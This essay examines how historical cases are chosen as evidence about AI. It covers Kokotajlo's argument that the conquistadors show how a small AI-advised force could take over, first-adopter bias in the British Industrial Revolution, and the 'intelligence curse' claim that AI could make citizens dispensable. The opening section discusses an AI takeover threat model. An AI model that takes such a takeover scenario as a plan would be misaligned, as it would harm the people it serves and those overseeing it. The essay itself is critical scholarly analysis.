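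A single deviant case can refute the model if the model allows no exceptions. Cortés's conquest of the Aztecs shows that a conqueror need not start out as the stronger side, but it doesn't show that a much weaker side can win a war. By the final assault on the Aztec capital in 1521, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies, against 80,000 to 300,000 defenders, so the two sides may have been evenly matched. Kokotajlo's own account in the talk fits the case well, since he describes takeover as a process of persuading people to obey, in which each victory brings allies for the next one. For AI, the essay suggests imagining a war between two groups of humans, one of which has AI advisers that end up in charge.

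#### How often small forces win

The three conquests can't show how often such attempts succeed, because Kokotajlo chose successful ones. He anticipates the charge of cherry-picking and replies that three such conquerors from one small region within a few decades are unlikely to be a coincidence. He adds that there were few failures to leave out, since the two largest empires in the Americas, the Aztec and the Inca, both fell.

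This defence is reasonable if each case is an empire that the conquistadors attacked, but the record is worse if each case is an expedition. When a listener at the talk asked about failed conquistadors, Kokotajlo estimated that between half a dozen and a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and died. Some failures were military. Juan Ponce de León was fatally wounded while trying to found a colony in Florida in 1521, and Afonso himself failed to take the port of Aden in 1513. With two conquests and ten failed expeditions, the success rate would be one in six. That would still be alarmingly high for an AI takeover, but it would support a different argument from "two out of two". Many of the failed expeditions never came across an empire to conquer, however, so some of them shouldn't count under the possibility principle.

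Kokotajlo had not heard of Afonso, the third case, before the day he began the essay. He predicted from Cortés and Pizarro that there would be similar stories from around the same time, and found one after about 20 minutes online. The successful prediction is some evidence for his claim, but anyone who searches the history of the period for conquerors is likely to find one. Because he wasn't looking for failures, the search could not have turned up evidence against the claim. Kokotajlo also thinks Pizarro probably learned from Cortés, so their conquests are not two fully independent successes. As he says, the closeness of the cases in time and place suggests a common cause, but it doesn't show what that cause was.

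#### Whether disease explains the conquests

Kokotajlo attributes the conquistadors' success to better technology combined with better strategy and diplomacy, which they had learned from earlier conquests. Several readers, including Matthew Barnett, replied that the main cause was disease. Smallpox had killed the Inca emperor and his heir before Pizarro arrived, and the civil war that Pizarro exploited was a fight over the succession. In most of Africa, tropical diseases killed the Europeans instead, which delayed conquest until the late nineteenth century. If the critics are right, the cases are precedents for an engineered pandemic and provide little evidence about small advantages in weapons or cunning.

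Kokotajlo answered that even if disease had cut the empires' strength by 90%, the invaders would have been outnumbered a thousand to one instead of ten thousand to one, and their victory would still need explaining. The critics thought that losing so many people destroys a society's ability to organise, so its power falls by much more than its population. This is the central disagreement, and the three conquests can't settle it. A better test would be to check whether small bands of outsiders took over other societies that lost a third or more of their people, such as those of Europe after the Black Death.

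The order of events in Mexico helps a little in separating the effect of disease from other causes. Cortés took the emperor hostage and ruled through him before smallpox reached the capital, so a tiny force could seize control of a government without an epidemic. But the city then rose against the Spaniards and, still before the epidemic, drove them out with heavy losses, although Cortés was left with allies and an army. The Spaniards came back and won after smallpox had swept through the region.

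Afonso is Kokotajlo's best answer to the critics, since neither plague nor civil war played a part in his success. He is also the least extreme of the three, because he wanted ports rather than whole empires and had more support from home. His case therefore does the most to rule out disease as the explanation, but gives the least support to the claim about conquering large territories.

Kokotajlo at first accepted part of the criticism and added a caveat that the lesson holds "in times of chaos & disruption, at least". He withdrew the caveat after reading three history books. The events in Mexico and Peru seem a good reason to keep some version of it. Keeping it would not weaken the argument much, because wars and political crises are common, and an AI could wait for one or cause one.

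Kokotajlo also drew his explanation from the same cases he offers as evidence for it. On Hertog's analysis, unusually successful cases are most likely to mislead when used this way, because their peculiarities look like part of the general mechanism. If experience and diplomacy were decisive, they should also distinguish the successful expeditions from the failures. To test this, one could list every armed European expedition outside Europe between 1490 and 1550 and score each for its weapons, its leaders' experience, its local allies and the presence of epidemics. Among expeditions with similar weapons, those with inexperienced leaders should have done clearly worse. If they did about as well, the deviant cases would still need another explanation.

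## First adopters and Britain's Industrial Revolution

People who expect AI to hurt workers often cite Britain's Industrial Revolution. On one well-known account, British workers waited about sixty years for a proper share of the gains. But Britain was the first country to industrialise, so its experience may be a poor guide to what happens in other countries.

First adopters usually have a reason to adopt early, and that reason is often connected with the result. A mill owner who pays high wages has more to gain from a labour-saving machine than one who pays low wages, and so buys it sooner. First adopters also have nobody to copy, so they make mistakes that later adopters can avoid. And they compete with rivals who have not changed yet, while later adopters face rivals, customers and lenders who have.

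### An energy-saving programme at 111 sites

Researchers can rarely measure how much first adopters differ from the rest, because few changes happen many times under controlled conditions. *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Allcott, 2015) examines an exception. The American company Opower worked with electricity utilities to send households letters that compared their energy use with their neighbours' and suggested ways to save energy. By February 2013, 58 utilities had started 111 randomised trials of these letters, covering 8.6 million households. Because the trials were randomised, each gives a trustworthy estimate of the letters' effect at its own site.

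Allcott used detailed data on 508,000 households at the first ten sites to predict the average electricity savings at the next 101. His two methods, which both allowed for differences between the households, gave predictions of 1.67% and 1.92% of electricity use, but the true average was 1.26%. In a national programme, an error of 0.41 to 0.66 percentage points would overstate the first year's savings by $560–920 million.

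Ten sites chosen at random would probably have given a more accurate estimate. The first ten averaged about 1.7%, nearly 0.4 points above the overall average of 1.31%. The effects at the 111 sites had a standard deviation of 0.45 points, so the average of ten random sites would typically be off by about 0.14 points.

Part of the explanation is that many utilities began with the households that used the most electricity. These households had more to cut and more reason to be embarrassed by the comparison. As a utility extended the programme to other customers, the effect fell by about 0.09 points with each new site.

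Utilities in richer and more environmentalist areas tended to sign up sooner, and their customers responded more strongly. Investor-owned utilities mostly waited until the early trials had succeeded or regulators demanded energy savings. Their customers responded less, perhaps because they gave less attention to what the company sent them.

Only the targeting of heavy users was deliberate. Opower's founders approached between 50 and 100 utilities to sign up their first ten, and had little idea where the letters would work best. The early results were unrepresentative even though nobody had set out to choose the most responsive areas.

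Correcting for known differences didn't solve the problem. At the early sites, households with electric heating tended to save more. More of the later households had it, so one of Allcott's methods raised its prediction by about 0.24 points, although the later sites actually saved less. Even the characteristics of the utilities, which he examined afterwards, explained just under a third of the decline in savings from earlier to later sites. Similarly, a historian who adjusts for Britain's coal and colonies may still miss whatever mattered most.

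First adopters can also differ in skill. Allcott describes two trials in the 1990s of an operation to clear the main artery in the neck. The trials admitted only experienced surgeons and hospitals with low death rates. After they succeeded, use of the operation nearly doubled, but death rates were significantly higher at hospitals that had not taken part. First adopters' results can also understate what a programme would achieve elsewhere, because an organisation keen enough to try a new programme may already have several good ones, which leaves less for the new one to achieve.

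### Followers who copy

The reasons for adopting something can change as it spreads. In *Institutional sources of change in the formal structure of organizations*, Tolbert and Zucker (1983) studied American cities that introduced civil service rules between 1880 and 1935. These rules required cities to hire on merit instead of political connections. Where no law forced the change, a city's characteristics predicted early adoption but not late adoption. They conclude that the early cities were dealing with problems of their own, while later ones adopted the rules because people had come to see them as part of proper city government.

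We therefore can't learn from the early cities why the later ones reformed. We may also overestimate what reform achieves if we judge by the early cities, since they had problems for it to solve, and a city that adopts rules for appearances may not enforce them. But comparing late adopters with cities that still had not reformed has one advantage. If a city's characteristics had little to do with whether it adopted late, they are less likely to explain any later difference between the two groups.

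The economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron made a similar argument about countries in *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective* (1962). He thought that late industrialisers followed a different path from Britain's. They could borrow technology that already worked, so they tended to grow in faster spurts, with larger factories and more heavy industry. They lacked the private capital that British industry had relied on and found substitutes, such as investment banks in Germany and the state in Russia. Gerschenkron also expected the most backward countries to hold down consumption the most to pay for this investment. If so, workers in later industrialisers should have done worse than Britain's.

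### Engels' pause

*Engels' pause* (Allen 2009) gives the standard account of how British workers fared. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46%, but the average real wage (what wages could buy) rose by only 12%. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and the real wage by 123%. Allen named the first period after Friedrich Engels, whose 1845 book described the misery of English workers.

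In Allen's explanation, new machinery made capital scarce. Factories, houses and railways all required investment, and employers could not easily substitute workers for capital. The return on capital rose from about 10% a year in the late eighteenth century to more than 20% in the middle of the nineteenth, and profits took a growing share of national income. Workers saved almost nothing, so investment had to come from landlords and capitalists. As profits grew, capitalists invested more, and by about 1850 there was enough capital to meet the needs of the new technology. After that, wages rose along with output.

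Population growth mattered too, because every additional worker needed housing and equipment. When Allen simulated the British economy without population growth, wages hardly lagged behind output.

Some writers now expect AI to produce a similar pause. *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI*, published in December 2025 by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank in Washington, objects to this comparison. It argues that Britain was still paying for the Napoleonic Wars after 1815, that bad weather ruined several harvests, and that productivity grew too slowly for either workers or owners to gain much. It also cites newer research in which workers did better than Allen thought.

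These objections conflict, because if wages kept up with output, there was no pause to explain. But if the war and the harvests did cause a pause, it came from Britain's particular circumstances and is little evidence about the effects of machines.

Allen had already considered the wars, the harvests and the Corn Laws, which kept food expensive until 1846. His model leaves them all out and still reproduces the pause. That is weaker evidence than it seems, because he set up the model to match the division of income in 1770 and 1860, when capital's share was 10% and 32%, so it was bound to show a large shift towards profits. The timing was the real test, and the model got it right. But a model that leaves out the war can still fit the data when the war made a difference.

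War is probably not the whole explanation, since real earnings rose by only about 2% between 1820 and 1830, well after the fighting ended. But the war debt and the Corn Laws outlasted the war, so they may have contributed to the slow wage growth. Slow productivity growth, ITIF's other objection, can explain why wages rose slowly but not why they rose more slowly than output.

### How the wage series and the dates change the answer

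ITIF's productivity figures match those in Crafts (2020), *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, except that ITIF seems to have mixed up two of them. It says labour productivity growth reached about 0.8% a year by 1860. In Crafts's paper, 0.8% is the upper estimate for growth in total factor productivity, which is the output growth that remains after allowing for additional labour, capital and land. Labour productivity, measured as output per worker, grew by 0.92% a year between 1830 and 1860.

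Crafts also corrects the best-known comparison. By Allen's own method, output per worker should have risen by 39% between 1780 and 1840, not 46%, and newer data give 38%. The rise in real wages over the same sixty years depends on whose estimates one uses:

| Wage series | Rise in real wages, 1780–1840 |
|---|---|
| Charles Feinstein | 12% |
| Feinstein's wages with Allen's price index | 18% |
| Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf | 35% |
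| Gregory Clark | 46.5% |

Wages grew less than a third as much as output in Feinstein's series, but more than output in Clark's. Crafts sees no good reason to prefer either of the two higher series. Allen argues that Clark's price index is worse than Feinstein's in some respects, and that even Clark's wages paused for part of the period. Citing only the 12% or only the 46.5% still hides a dispute among specialists.

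The choice of years matters about as much. The next table uses Crafts's figures, with Allen's price index for real earnings. The last column measures the same wages against the prices of everything Britain produced, instead of the prices of what workers bought.

| Years | Output per worker | Real earnings | Wages at the prices of British output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1770–1820 | +16% | +12% | +12% |
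| 1790–1830 | +20% | +5% | +27% |
| 1780–1840 | +38% | +21% | +44% |
| 1780–1850 | +48% | +42% | +70% |
| 1820–1850 | +33% | +33% | +47% |

(Crafts averages wages over five years, which is probably why real earnings rise by 21% here between 1780 and 1840 and by 18% in the previous table.)

A pessimist could choose 1790–1830, when output grew four times as much as earnings, while an optimist could choose 1820–1850, when they grew equally. Moving the end date from 1840 to 1850 reduces the gap between output and earnings growth from 18 percentage points to 7. Hirschman's conclusion about Chile similarly depended on where his figures stopped. The start date has a similar effect. Allen's earlier paper, *Capital accumulation, technological change, and the distribution of income*, covered 1800 to 1840 and found that output per worker rose by 37% while wages stagnated. Crafts's figures for the same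 period show growth of 26% in output and 16% in earnings.

To support the claim that a powerful new general-purpose technology held wages down, a case should come from a period when the technology was widespread. Crafts estimates that steam added only 0.02 percentage points a year to the growth of output per worker between 1800 and 1830, and 0.41 points between 1850 and 1870, by which time wages were rising with output. The pause in wage growth therefore came mostly before steam was widespread, although textile machinery had spread earlier.

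The last column of the table is relevant to a different claim, that capitalists gained at workers' expense. Britain exported a lot of cotton cloth, which was getting cheaper, while workers spent much of their money on food. The purchasing power of their wages could therefore grow more slowly than output without their share of national income falling. On Crafts's figures, labour's share rose from 56% in 1800 to 60% in 1860, whereas Allen had it falling to 44%. Profits grew from 17% of national income in 1770 to 31% in 1860, but mainly at the expense of landowners, whose share fell from 22% to 8.5%.

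The evidence is fairly strong that living standards lagged behind output between 1780 and 1840, though the claim does not hold in Clark's series. The evidence that machines transferred income from workers to capitalists is much weaker. Both claims are about averages, which don't show what happened to particular trades. Hand-loom weavers earned 75 pence a week in 1770, 276 pence in 1805 and 75 pence again by 1830. Their number fell from 240,000 in 1820 to 43,000 in 1850.

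### Whether later industrialisers had a pause

Norway industrialised later than Britain but also had a pause, which is evidence against the idea that the pause came from being first. Bengtsson (2016), in *Inequality and the working class in Scandinavia 1800 to 1910*, found that Norwegian real wages rose by 9% between 1840 and 1870, while output per head rose by 37%, a gap at least as large as Britain's. Danish farm workers also fell behind for most of the period from the mid-1820s to 1870, although urban workers did better.

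Sweden is the clearest exception. Ericsson and Molinder (2020), in *Economic Growth and the Development of Real Wages*, used official records of building workers' pay from across the country. Between 1831 and 1900, output per head rose by 120% and the real wages of unskilled building workers by about 175%. Nearly all of the wage growth came after 1855, as Sweden industrialised.

Ericsson and Molinder also compared countries at the same level of income, which is a better test than comparing them in the same year. They measured wages in "respectability baskets", each a fixed set of goods for a family. As Swedish output per head grew from about $2,000 to $3,500 in modern prices, the number of baskets an unskilled worker's pay could buy rose from about 1.5 to almost 2.5. When Britain passed through the same income range, the number in London stayed at about 1.5. Wages also mostly stagnated in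 Amsterdam, Antwerp and Paris at similar stages.

Britain's experience was therefore neither unique nor a general law of industrialisation. The supply of labour explains some of the difference. Norway's population grew by 1.2–1.4% a year in the 1840s and 1850s, and Britain's by 1.1% a year between 1770 and 1820. Sweden's grew by only about 0.5% a year in the 1880s, when many Swedes were emigrating to the United States. Wages rose faster in Swedish counties with more emigration, although Ericsson and Molinder warn that this is only a correlation. In Norway, too, wages began to grow faster than output as emigration increased.

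Denmark fits this explanation less well. Its wages also began to outpace output after 1870, but its emigration rate in the 1880s was less than half of Sweden's. Bengtsson suggests that international causes may have contributed, and says it is hard to separate the effects of emigration from those of price changes and the growth of trade unions.

Workers in a follower country may also have a chance to emigrate that workers in the first adopter lack. Swedish workers could leave for the United States, which was also industrialising, so employers at home had to pay more to keep them. British workers in 1800 had no richer industrial country to move to.

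Having rivals who had already industrialised seems to have helped Swedish workers but held back Japanese ones. Broadberry, Fukao and Settsu (2025), in *How did Japan catch-up with the West?*, found that Japanese exporters succeeded partly because manufacturing productivity rose and partly because real wages grew slowly, which kept their costs below those of established competitors. Gerschenkron expected late industrialisers to squeeze consumption, and Japan fits that view better than Sweden, which is evidence against it. It would therefore be a mistake to correct Britain's record by a fixed amount and apply the result to later adopters.

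The reason Britain industrialised first may also have affected its wages. Allen's *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective*, discussed in *What if they gave an Industrial Revolution and nobody came?*, argues that inventors and manufacturers turned to machines where labour was expensive and energy cheap. British wages were already among the highest in the world in the eighteenth century. Like the households that used the most electricity, British employers had the most to save. In a country with low wages, employers would have had less reason to buy the same machines, which would have replaced fewer workers at first.

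### When to rely on a first adopter

A first adopter is good evidence about a target that is also going first, or about a mechanism that works the same way for first adopters and followers. It is poor evidence about how much followers will gain or lose. The table applies this rule to some questions about AI.

| Question | Is a first adopter good evidence? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| How might a government use a temporary monopoly on a far more capable AI? | Yes | That government would also have no precedent to follow |
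| Can automating one task raise demand for people who do the next one? | Yes | The mechanism doesn't depend on imitation |
| How much will an ordinary hospital gain from an AI tool tested at leading hospitals? | No | Leading hospitals may have more skilled staff and better equipment |
| Will wages lag behind output in countries that adopt AI late? | No | Those countries will trade and compete with others that already use it |
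| Can a country that waits catch up later? | No | A first adopter never had to catch up |

The American monopoly on the atomic bomb is a suitable case for the first question, and British weaving is useful for the second. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, explains that spinning machines made yarn cheaper, which increased the demand for cloth and raised weavers' wages until machines took over weaving too. People who check the work of AI systems could go through the same sequence, with demand for them growing until AI can do the checking. The mechanism requires only that one task is automated before the next and that people buy much more of the output when it gets cheaper.

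Followers are better cases for the other questions. To study catching up, one would look at countries such as Japan, where output per head was 29% of the British level in 1890, 42% in 1925 and 114% in 1990. To estimate the effect on an ordinary hospital or company, one would list adopters in the order they began and check whether results differ between earlier and later ones. In Allcott's study, the sites that started after January 2012 had an average effect of only 1.05%. They would have been a better guide to the next site than the first ten or the average of all 111.

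Whether the target is the first of its kind can depend on how one describes it. An AI system that could do all the work of its own developers would be the first such technology, but AI is also the latest in a line of general-purpose technologies that includes steam, electricity and computers. Kishtainy points out that computers raised productivity much faster than steam had, and suggests that societies have become better at putting new technologies to use. Someone estimating how soon AI will raise productivity across the economy should therefore give more weight to computers than to steam, and treat Britain's wait after James Watt's 1769 patent as unusually long.

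## Matched pairs, tested on the claim that AI will make citizens dispensable

Ericsson and Molinder compared Swedish and British wages at the same level of income, so income could not explain the difference they found. Political scientists extend this idea by matching cases on as many features as they can. The two cases in a most similar pair are alike in most relevant respects but differ in one that matters to the argument. A most different pair has little in common except the suspected cause and the outcome.

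John Stuart Mill described the logic of both designs in *A System of Logic* (1843). His method of difference compares two cases that differ in only one circumstance. If the outcome occurs in only one case, that circumstance must be at least part of the cause. His method of agreement compares cases that all have the outcome but share only one other circumstance, which must then be the cause.

Skocpol used both methods to study revolutions. France, Russia and China were very different societies that all had social revolutions, so a feature that one of them lacked can't be necessary for a social revolution. Japan had a crisis much like France's but no revolution, so such a crisis isn't sufficient for one. Most different cases can rule out supposed necessary conditions, and most similar cases can rule out supposed sufficient ones, but neither design is as good at proving an explanation.

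### Why a pair can mislead

Mill himself thought his methods would not work in politics. To find out whether tariffs make a country richer, a researcher would need two countries alike in everything except their tariffs, and Mill considered it absurd to expect to find them. Suppose 50 countries differ on ten yes-or-no features, each present in half of the countries and unrelated to the others. Only about one of the 1,225 possible pairs will match on all ten features, and that pair may not differ in X. Writers therefore have to accept some mismatches, each of which is a rival explanation. Japan differed from France in both its bureaucracy and its landed class, so comparing the two can't show which mattered.

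Seawright and Gerring note that most techniques for choosing cases require knowing each one well. *Case Selection via Matching* (Nielsen 2016) shows how statistical matching can find the most similar pairs instead, although no method can match countries on features that nobody recorded.

Even a perfect match leaves other problems. Different causes can produce the same outcome. If one country prevents coups by paying its officers well and another by dividing its army, the method of agreement will rule out both explanations, because neither applies to both countries. Causes can also depend on each other. If two houses have a gas leak and only one explodes, because somebody lit a match there, the leak is still part of the cause even though both houses had one.

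Chance matters too when a cause only makes an outcome more likely. Suppose X raises the chance of Y from 30% to 60%. In a perfectly matched pair, there is a 42% chance that Y occurs only in the case with X, a 46% chance that both cases turn out the same way, and a 12% chance that Y occurs only in the case without X. If X had no effect and Y had a 45% chance in each case, Y would still occur only in the case with X 25% of the time. Finding such a pair therefore multiplies the odds that X has this effect, rather than none, by only about 1.7, and by less if someone went looking for one. In simulations, Pluemper, Troeger and Neumayer (2019) found that rules for selecting cases differ strongly in how reliably they lead to valid causal conclusions.

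### The intelligence curse

In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that advanced AI could remove the reasons governments and companies have for looking after ordinary people. The reasons they give are that people bring in money, through taxes or profits, and affect who holds power, through votes or the threat of revolt. A government that depends on taxes builds schools, roads and courts because educated and secure citizens produce more.

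If AI could do almost all work more cheaply than people, that investment would stop paying. Companies would have no reason to hire, and governments would get their money by taxing AI companies. Parents might still want human teachers, but nobody with money would have a reason to fund the schools. A country that taxed its AI companies to give everyone an income might fall behind rivals that did not.

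Drago and Laine's main precedent is the rentier state, which lives on payments for a natural resource instead of taxes on its citizens. They expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil. Oil can run out, which gives its owners a reason to develop the rest of the economy, and it can't replace soldiers or officials.

Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, cite rentier states when they argue that losing citizens' taxes would weaken democracy. *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on AI, makes the same comparison and names Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as states where most citizens live in "abject poverty". That description is badly wrong for Oman, the standard example of a generous oil state.

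Drago and Laine are more careful, and their historical cases do several different jobs:

| Cases | What Drago and Laine use them for |
|---|---|
| Venezuela, Saudi Arabia, Norway, Oman | Some states already earn most of their money from a resource |
| Democratic Republic of the Congo | Great mineral wealth can exist alongside mass poverty |
| Oman and Equatorial Guinea | Oil states can become generous or neglectful |
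| Norway | Good institutions can prevent neglect |
| Saudi Arabia's current reforms | Diversifying the economy gives rulers a reason to care about people |
| Oman and other Gulf monarchies | Fear of revolt can make rulers generous |
| Farming, industrialisation, bronze and iron weapons | Material incentives shape societies in the long run |

None of these cases compares a country that has oil with a similar country that doesn't, although the argument is about what happens when a government gets that kind of income.

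### Oman and Equatorial Guinea

The closest match in the series is between Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which Eibl and Hertog (2023) compare in *From Rents to Welfare*. Both countries received slightly more than $8,000 per person in resource rents between 1995 and 2014. Both were very poor in the 1970s, when autocrats who would rule for decades came to power. Eibl and Hertog report that child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per thousand live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109.

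Eibl and Hertog seem to have swapped the labels for infant mortality, which counts deaths before the first birthday, and child mortality, which usually counts deaths before the fifth. The World Bank figures in FRED's *Infant Mortality Rate for Oman* are 156.9 and 9.5, close to the numbers Eibl and Hertog call child mortality. For Equatorial Guinea in 2010, UNICEF's *Equatorial Guinea* gives an under-five rate of 109.4, while FRED's *Infant Mortality Rate for Equatorial Guinea* gives an infant rate of 75.1.

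UNICEF's *Oman* gives an under-five rate of 11.7 for 2010, so the gap between the countries on that measure was about nine to one, not twelve to one. The correction also makes the pair better matched at the start. IndexMundi's *Oman*, which republishes United Nations estimates, puts the 1971 rate at 216, much closer to 263 than 159 is. These early figures are rough. For 1970, the same series has 229, while *Addressing the Threat of Chronic Diseases in Oman* (2008) has 181.

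The dates are a bigger problem than the labels. Eibl and Hertog match the two countries' rents from 1995, but count deaths from 1971. Equatorial Guinea became a large oil producer only in the mid-1990s, so only Oman had oil money for most of the time between 1971 and 1995. The next table shows the decline in under-five mortality measured in three ways, assuming that the figure of 263 is an under-five rate.

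| Comparison | Oman | Equatorial Guinea |
|---|---|---|
| 1971 to 2010 | 216 to 12 (−95%) | 263 to 109 (−59%) |
| 1995 to 2014, when rents were similar | 24 to 11 (−54%) | 170 to 95 (−44%) |
| 15 years from a rate of about 170 | 168 to 39 (−77%), from 1975 | 170 to 109 (−36%), from 1995 |

In the years when the rents matched, the two declines were fairly close. But Oman had little room left for improvement by then, so the last row is a fairer test. Starting from almost the same death rate and with oil money coming in, Oman cut the rate by about three quarters in 15 years and Equatorial Guinea by about a third. The contrast remains, but it is smaller than in the original figures.

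From 1995 the two countries had roughly similar rents, so those years can't show what effect rents have. Oman's earlier start with oil money may be part of the reason its children were already much safer by 1995, but too much else differed between the two countries to say how large a part. Eibl and Hertog asked instead why some oil states are generous and others aren't. They concluded that rulers spend oil money on the public when an organised movement threatens to overthrow them.

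The pair alone doesn't establish that answer either, since the two countries differ in many other ways, including region and foreign patrons. *When Does Oil Harm Child Mortality?* offers another explanation. In autocracies, oil is most likely to harm children's survival when leaders expect a short time in office, because they then spend the money on supporters they need now. Both autocrats stayed in power for decades, but the comparison doesn't show how long each expected to stay.

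Eibl and Hertog's better evidence comes from Oman itself. Oil revenue was already growing under Sultan Said, who in 1968 gave 75% of his budget to defence, 1.3% to health and 0.8% to education. Marxist rebels in the south wanted to take over the whole country, and by 1970 British diplomats feared that the rebels or their allies might succeed. That July, Said's son Qaboos deposed him with British support. The number of schoolchildren rose from 750 in June to 10,000 by the end of the year, and the number of schools rose from three in 1970 to 68 in 1973.

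This before-and-after comparison is within one country, which had oil money in both periods, but the ruler changed as well as the threat. Said had faced the same rebels and concluded that schools would make things worse, telling the British, "This is why you lost India, you educated the people". Oil revenue was also rising, and British advisers were pressing for development.

Eibl and Hertog therefore tested the idea on other countries. In oil-rich countries that faced a movement trying to seize the central government, they estimate that secondary school enrolment was 15 percentage points higher over the next 15 years than it would otherwise have been. That estimate rests on nine countries, and the overall pattern is clear only for left-wing movements. They found no consistent improvement in oil-poor countries facing the same kind of threat. Oil, like the gas leak, may therefore be part of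 the cause in combination with something else, and we can't rule it out just because Oman and Equatorial Guinea both had it.

### What would measure the effect of oil money

Drago and Laine quote Eibl and Hertog as expecting oil-rich regimes, all else being equal, to enrich a small elite and provide little welfare. This prediction is close to the central claim of the intelligence curse, but Eibl and Hertog took it from earlier theory. They say they have not tested whether unthreatened oil states provide less welfare than states without oil, and that their research design can't test this. They suggest studying oil discoveries instead.

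A suitable pair would be two countries that were alike until one of them found oil. The effect on child mortality would then be

(change in the country that found oil) − (change in the country that did not)

The two countries should have had similar incomes before one of them found oil. Suppose two equally poor countries each have a child mortality rate of 150. One finds oil, its income quadruples and its rate falls to 100, while the other's falls to 120. Oil has lowered mortality by 20. But someone who compared the oil country with others at its new income level, where the rate might be 30, would think oil had raised mortality by 70.

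This mistake is common. According to Eibl and Hertog, most studies find that resource wealth harms health and education, but most of them adjust for current income, which oil increases. A few studies that adjust only for conditions before the oil find that oil improves human development.

Even in Equatorial Guinea, the country that best illustrates neglect, child mortality fell faster after the oil money arrived. On UNICEF's figures, under-five mortality fell by 0.8% a year between 1990 and 1995, and by 2.9% a year between 1995 and 2010. This doesn't prove that oil helped, because child mortality fell quickly in much of Africa after 2000. Comparing the country with a neighbour without oil would show how much of the improvement would have happened anyway. But there is no sign in these figures that children were safer before the oil.

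Drago and Laine could fairly reply that oil makes a government richer, which may help citizens, and also makes it less dependent on them, which may hurt them. Their claim about incentives concerns the second effect, and an oil discovery shows only the combined effect. But the combined effect determines how citizens fare, and AI would probably make governments richer too.

### Norway, Congo and established democracies

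Norway's oil fund holds more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person. The Democratic Republic of the Congo has minerals worth an estimated $24 trillion, but 73.5% of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024.

The two are almost useless as a matched pair, because they differ in nearly everything that could affect poverty. The World Bank, in the passage Drago and Laine quote on Congo, blames war, political upheaval and authoritarian rule. The $24 trillion is also the wrong measure of X, since minerals still in the ground give a government no income.

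By Drago and Laine's figures, Norway's government gets about 30% of its revenue from oil, and Congo's gets about a third from mining. The two countries depend on resources to nearly the same degree, so comparing them, like comparing Oman and Equatorial Guinea, can't show what dependence does. Drago and Laine suggest that we will know the intelligence curse is taking hold when governments' revenue looks more like that of Norway, Saudi Arabia or Congo than the rich-country average, where corporate taxes provide 11.5%. But Norway and Congo look almost the same on that measure, so we can learn little from it about how citizens will fare.

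Norway is still useful as a deviant case, because it refutes the claim that resource wealth always leads to neglect. Comparing Norway with Sweden, a neighbouring democracy with almost no oil, would better show what oil did there. Congo should likewise be compared with a country that was equally poor and violent but had few minerals.

Studies of many countries are more informative about institutions. Drago and Laine cite 2019 research by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but states with relatively high levels of democracy avoided the harm. Their study is closer to the right design because it follows countries through a change in X. But it measures democracy rather than spending on citizens, and countries that were already democratic probably had other advantages.

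Guyana is a harder test than Norway because it is a deeply divided society. Swenson and Schmoll, in *Ballots over Barrels*, argue that oil has not transformed Guyana's politics in the way the theory of a political resource curse suggests it would. They say the threats to its democracy come from winner-take-all elections, ethnic division and politicians' weak commitment to democratic rules. But Guyana began producing oil only in 2019, so this is early evidence.

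Drago and Laine accept that strong institutions can prevent neglect, but doubt that many countries could copy Norway. They quote the Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, who points out that the country had a stable democracy, a capable bureaucracy and little corruption before it found oil. This is a good reason to worry about countries with weak institutions, but less of a reason to expect neglect in the United States, which is also an old democracy and is home to several leading AI companies.

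### Whether fear of revolt would protect people

Oman is a difficult exception for Drago and Laine because it became generous without becoming democratic. They give three reasons why it should not reassure us about AI.

First, they say the curse remains because a ruler who gives in to a threat still has an incentive to neglect people. This fits poorly with their premise that rulers care about people for two reasons, one of which is that people affect a ruler's hold on power.

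They also expect such concessions to be unstable, because the ruler can go back to repression. Oman's history is evidence against this. Its left-wing movements had almost disappeared by the late 1970s, yet Eibl and Hertog report that the government has stayed generous ever since. They argue that welfare programmes tend to last, partly because cutting them would give opponents a cause to rally around.

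The third objection is much stronger. AI could let a government detect almost any plot, and autonomous drones could let it put down an uprising. If so, rulers would no longer need to fear giving opponents a cause, which was one reason for Oman's generosity. Eibl and Hertog found that oil-rich rulers often increased repression and welfare together, so a stronger security force need not mean less welfare. But those forces, like every oil state's army so far, were made up of people whose loyalty the ruler needed.

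Drago and Laine conclude that democracy is probably necessary for breaking the curse. Norway and Oman, treated as a most different pair, are evidence against that if the outcome is whether oil wealth reaches ordinary people. Norway is a democracy and Oman is an absolute monarchy, but both used oil to pay for broad public benefits. Both may have done so because leaders who neglected the public risked losing power, through elections in Norway and revolution in Oman. This explanation comes after the fact, and the two countries may have succeeded for unrelated reasons, but the explanation does fit Eibl and Hertog's wider results.

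The oil cases therefore only weakly support the claim that governments neglect people once they stop needing their taxes, even before allowing for states that owe their existence to oil. Equatorial Guinea shows that a rich government can neglect its people, but not that the oil made it do so. The cases more strongly support the idea that rulers provide for people who can remove them. If that is right, the danger from AI depends less on who pays taxes than on whether governments still need human soldiers, police and officials. Kulveit and colleagues include the security forces in their argument for this reason.

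Drago and Laine say the pull of incentives is strong but "not absolute". In their essay on the social contract, they also cite research by MacInnes and colleagues on ancient weapons. Bronze was scarce, so a small elite in chariots could dominate the battlefield. Iron later made it possible to arm much of the population, after which power spread more widely and economic inequality fell. This comparison varies the number of people a ruler needed in order to fight, which is the factor the argument depends on, but much else changed over those centuries. A better-matched pair would be two states of the same period and similar wealth, one with a mass conscript army and the other relying on a small force of foreign mercenaries. If the argument is right, the first should have spent more on its people.

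## Judging lists of examples from optimists and pessimists

Most people see historical evidence about AI in lists that someone else made. An optimist might list five inventions that people wrongly feared, or a pessimist might list five societies that a stronger newcomer destroyed. Readers can check whether each story is true, but the list's value depends mostly on how many other stories the author passed over, which readers can't see.

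### What five harmless technologies prove

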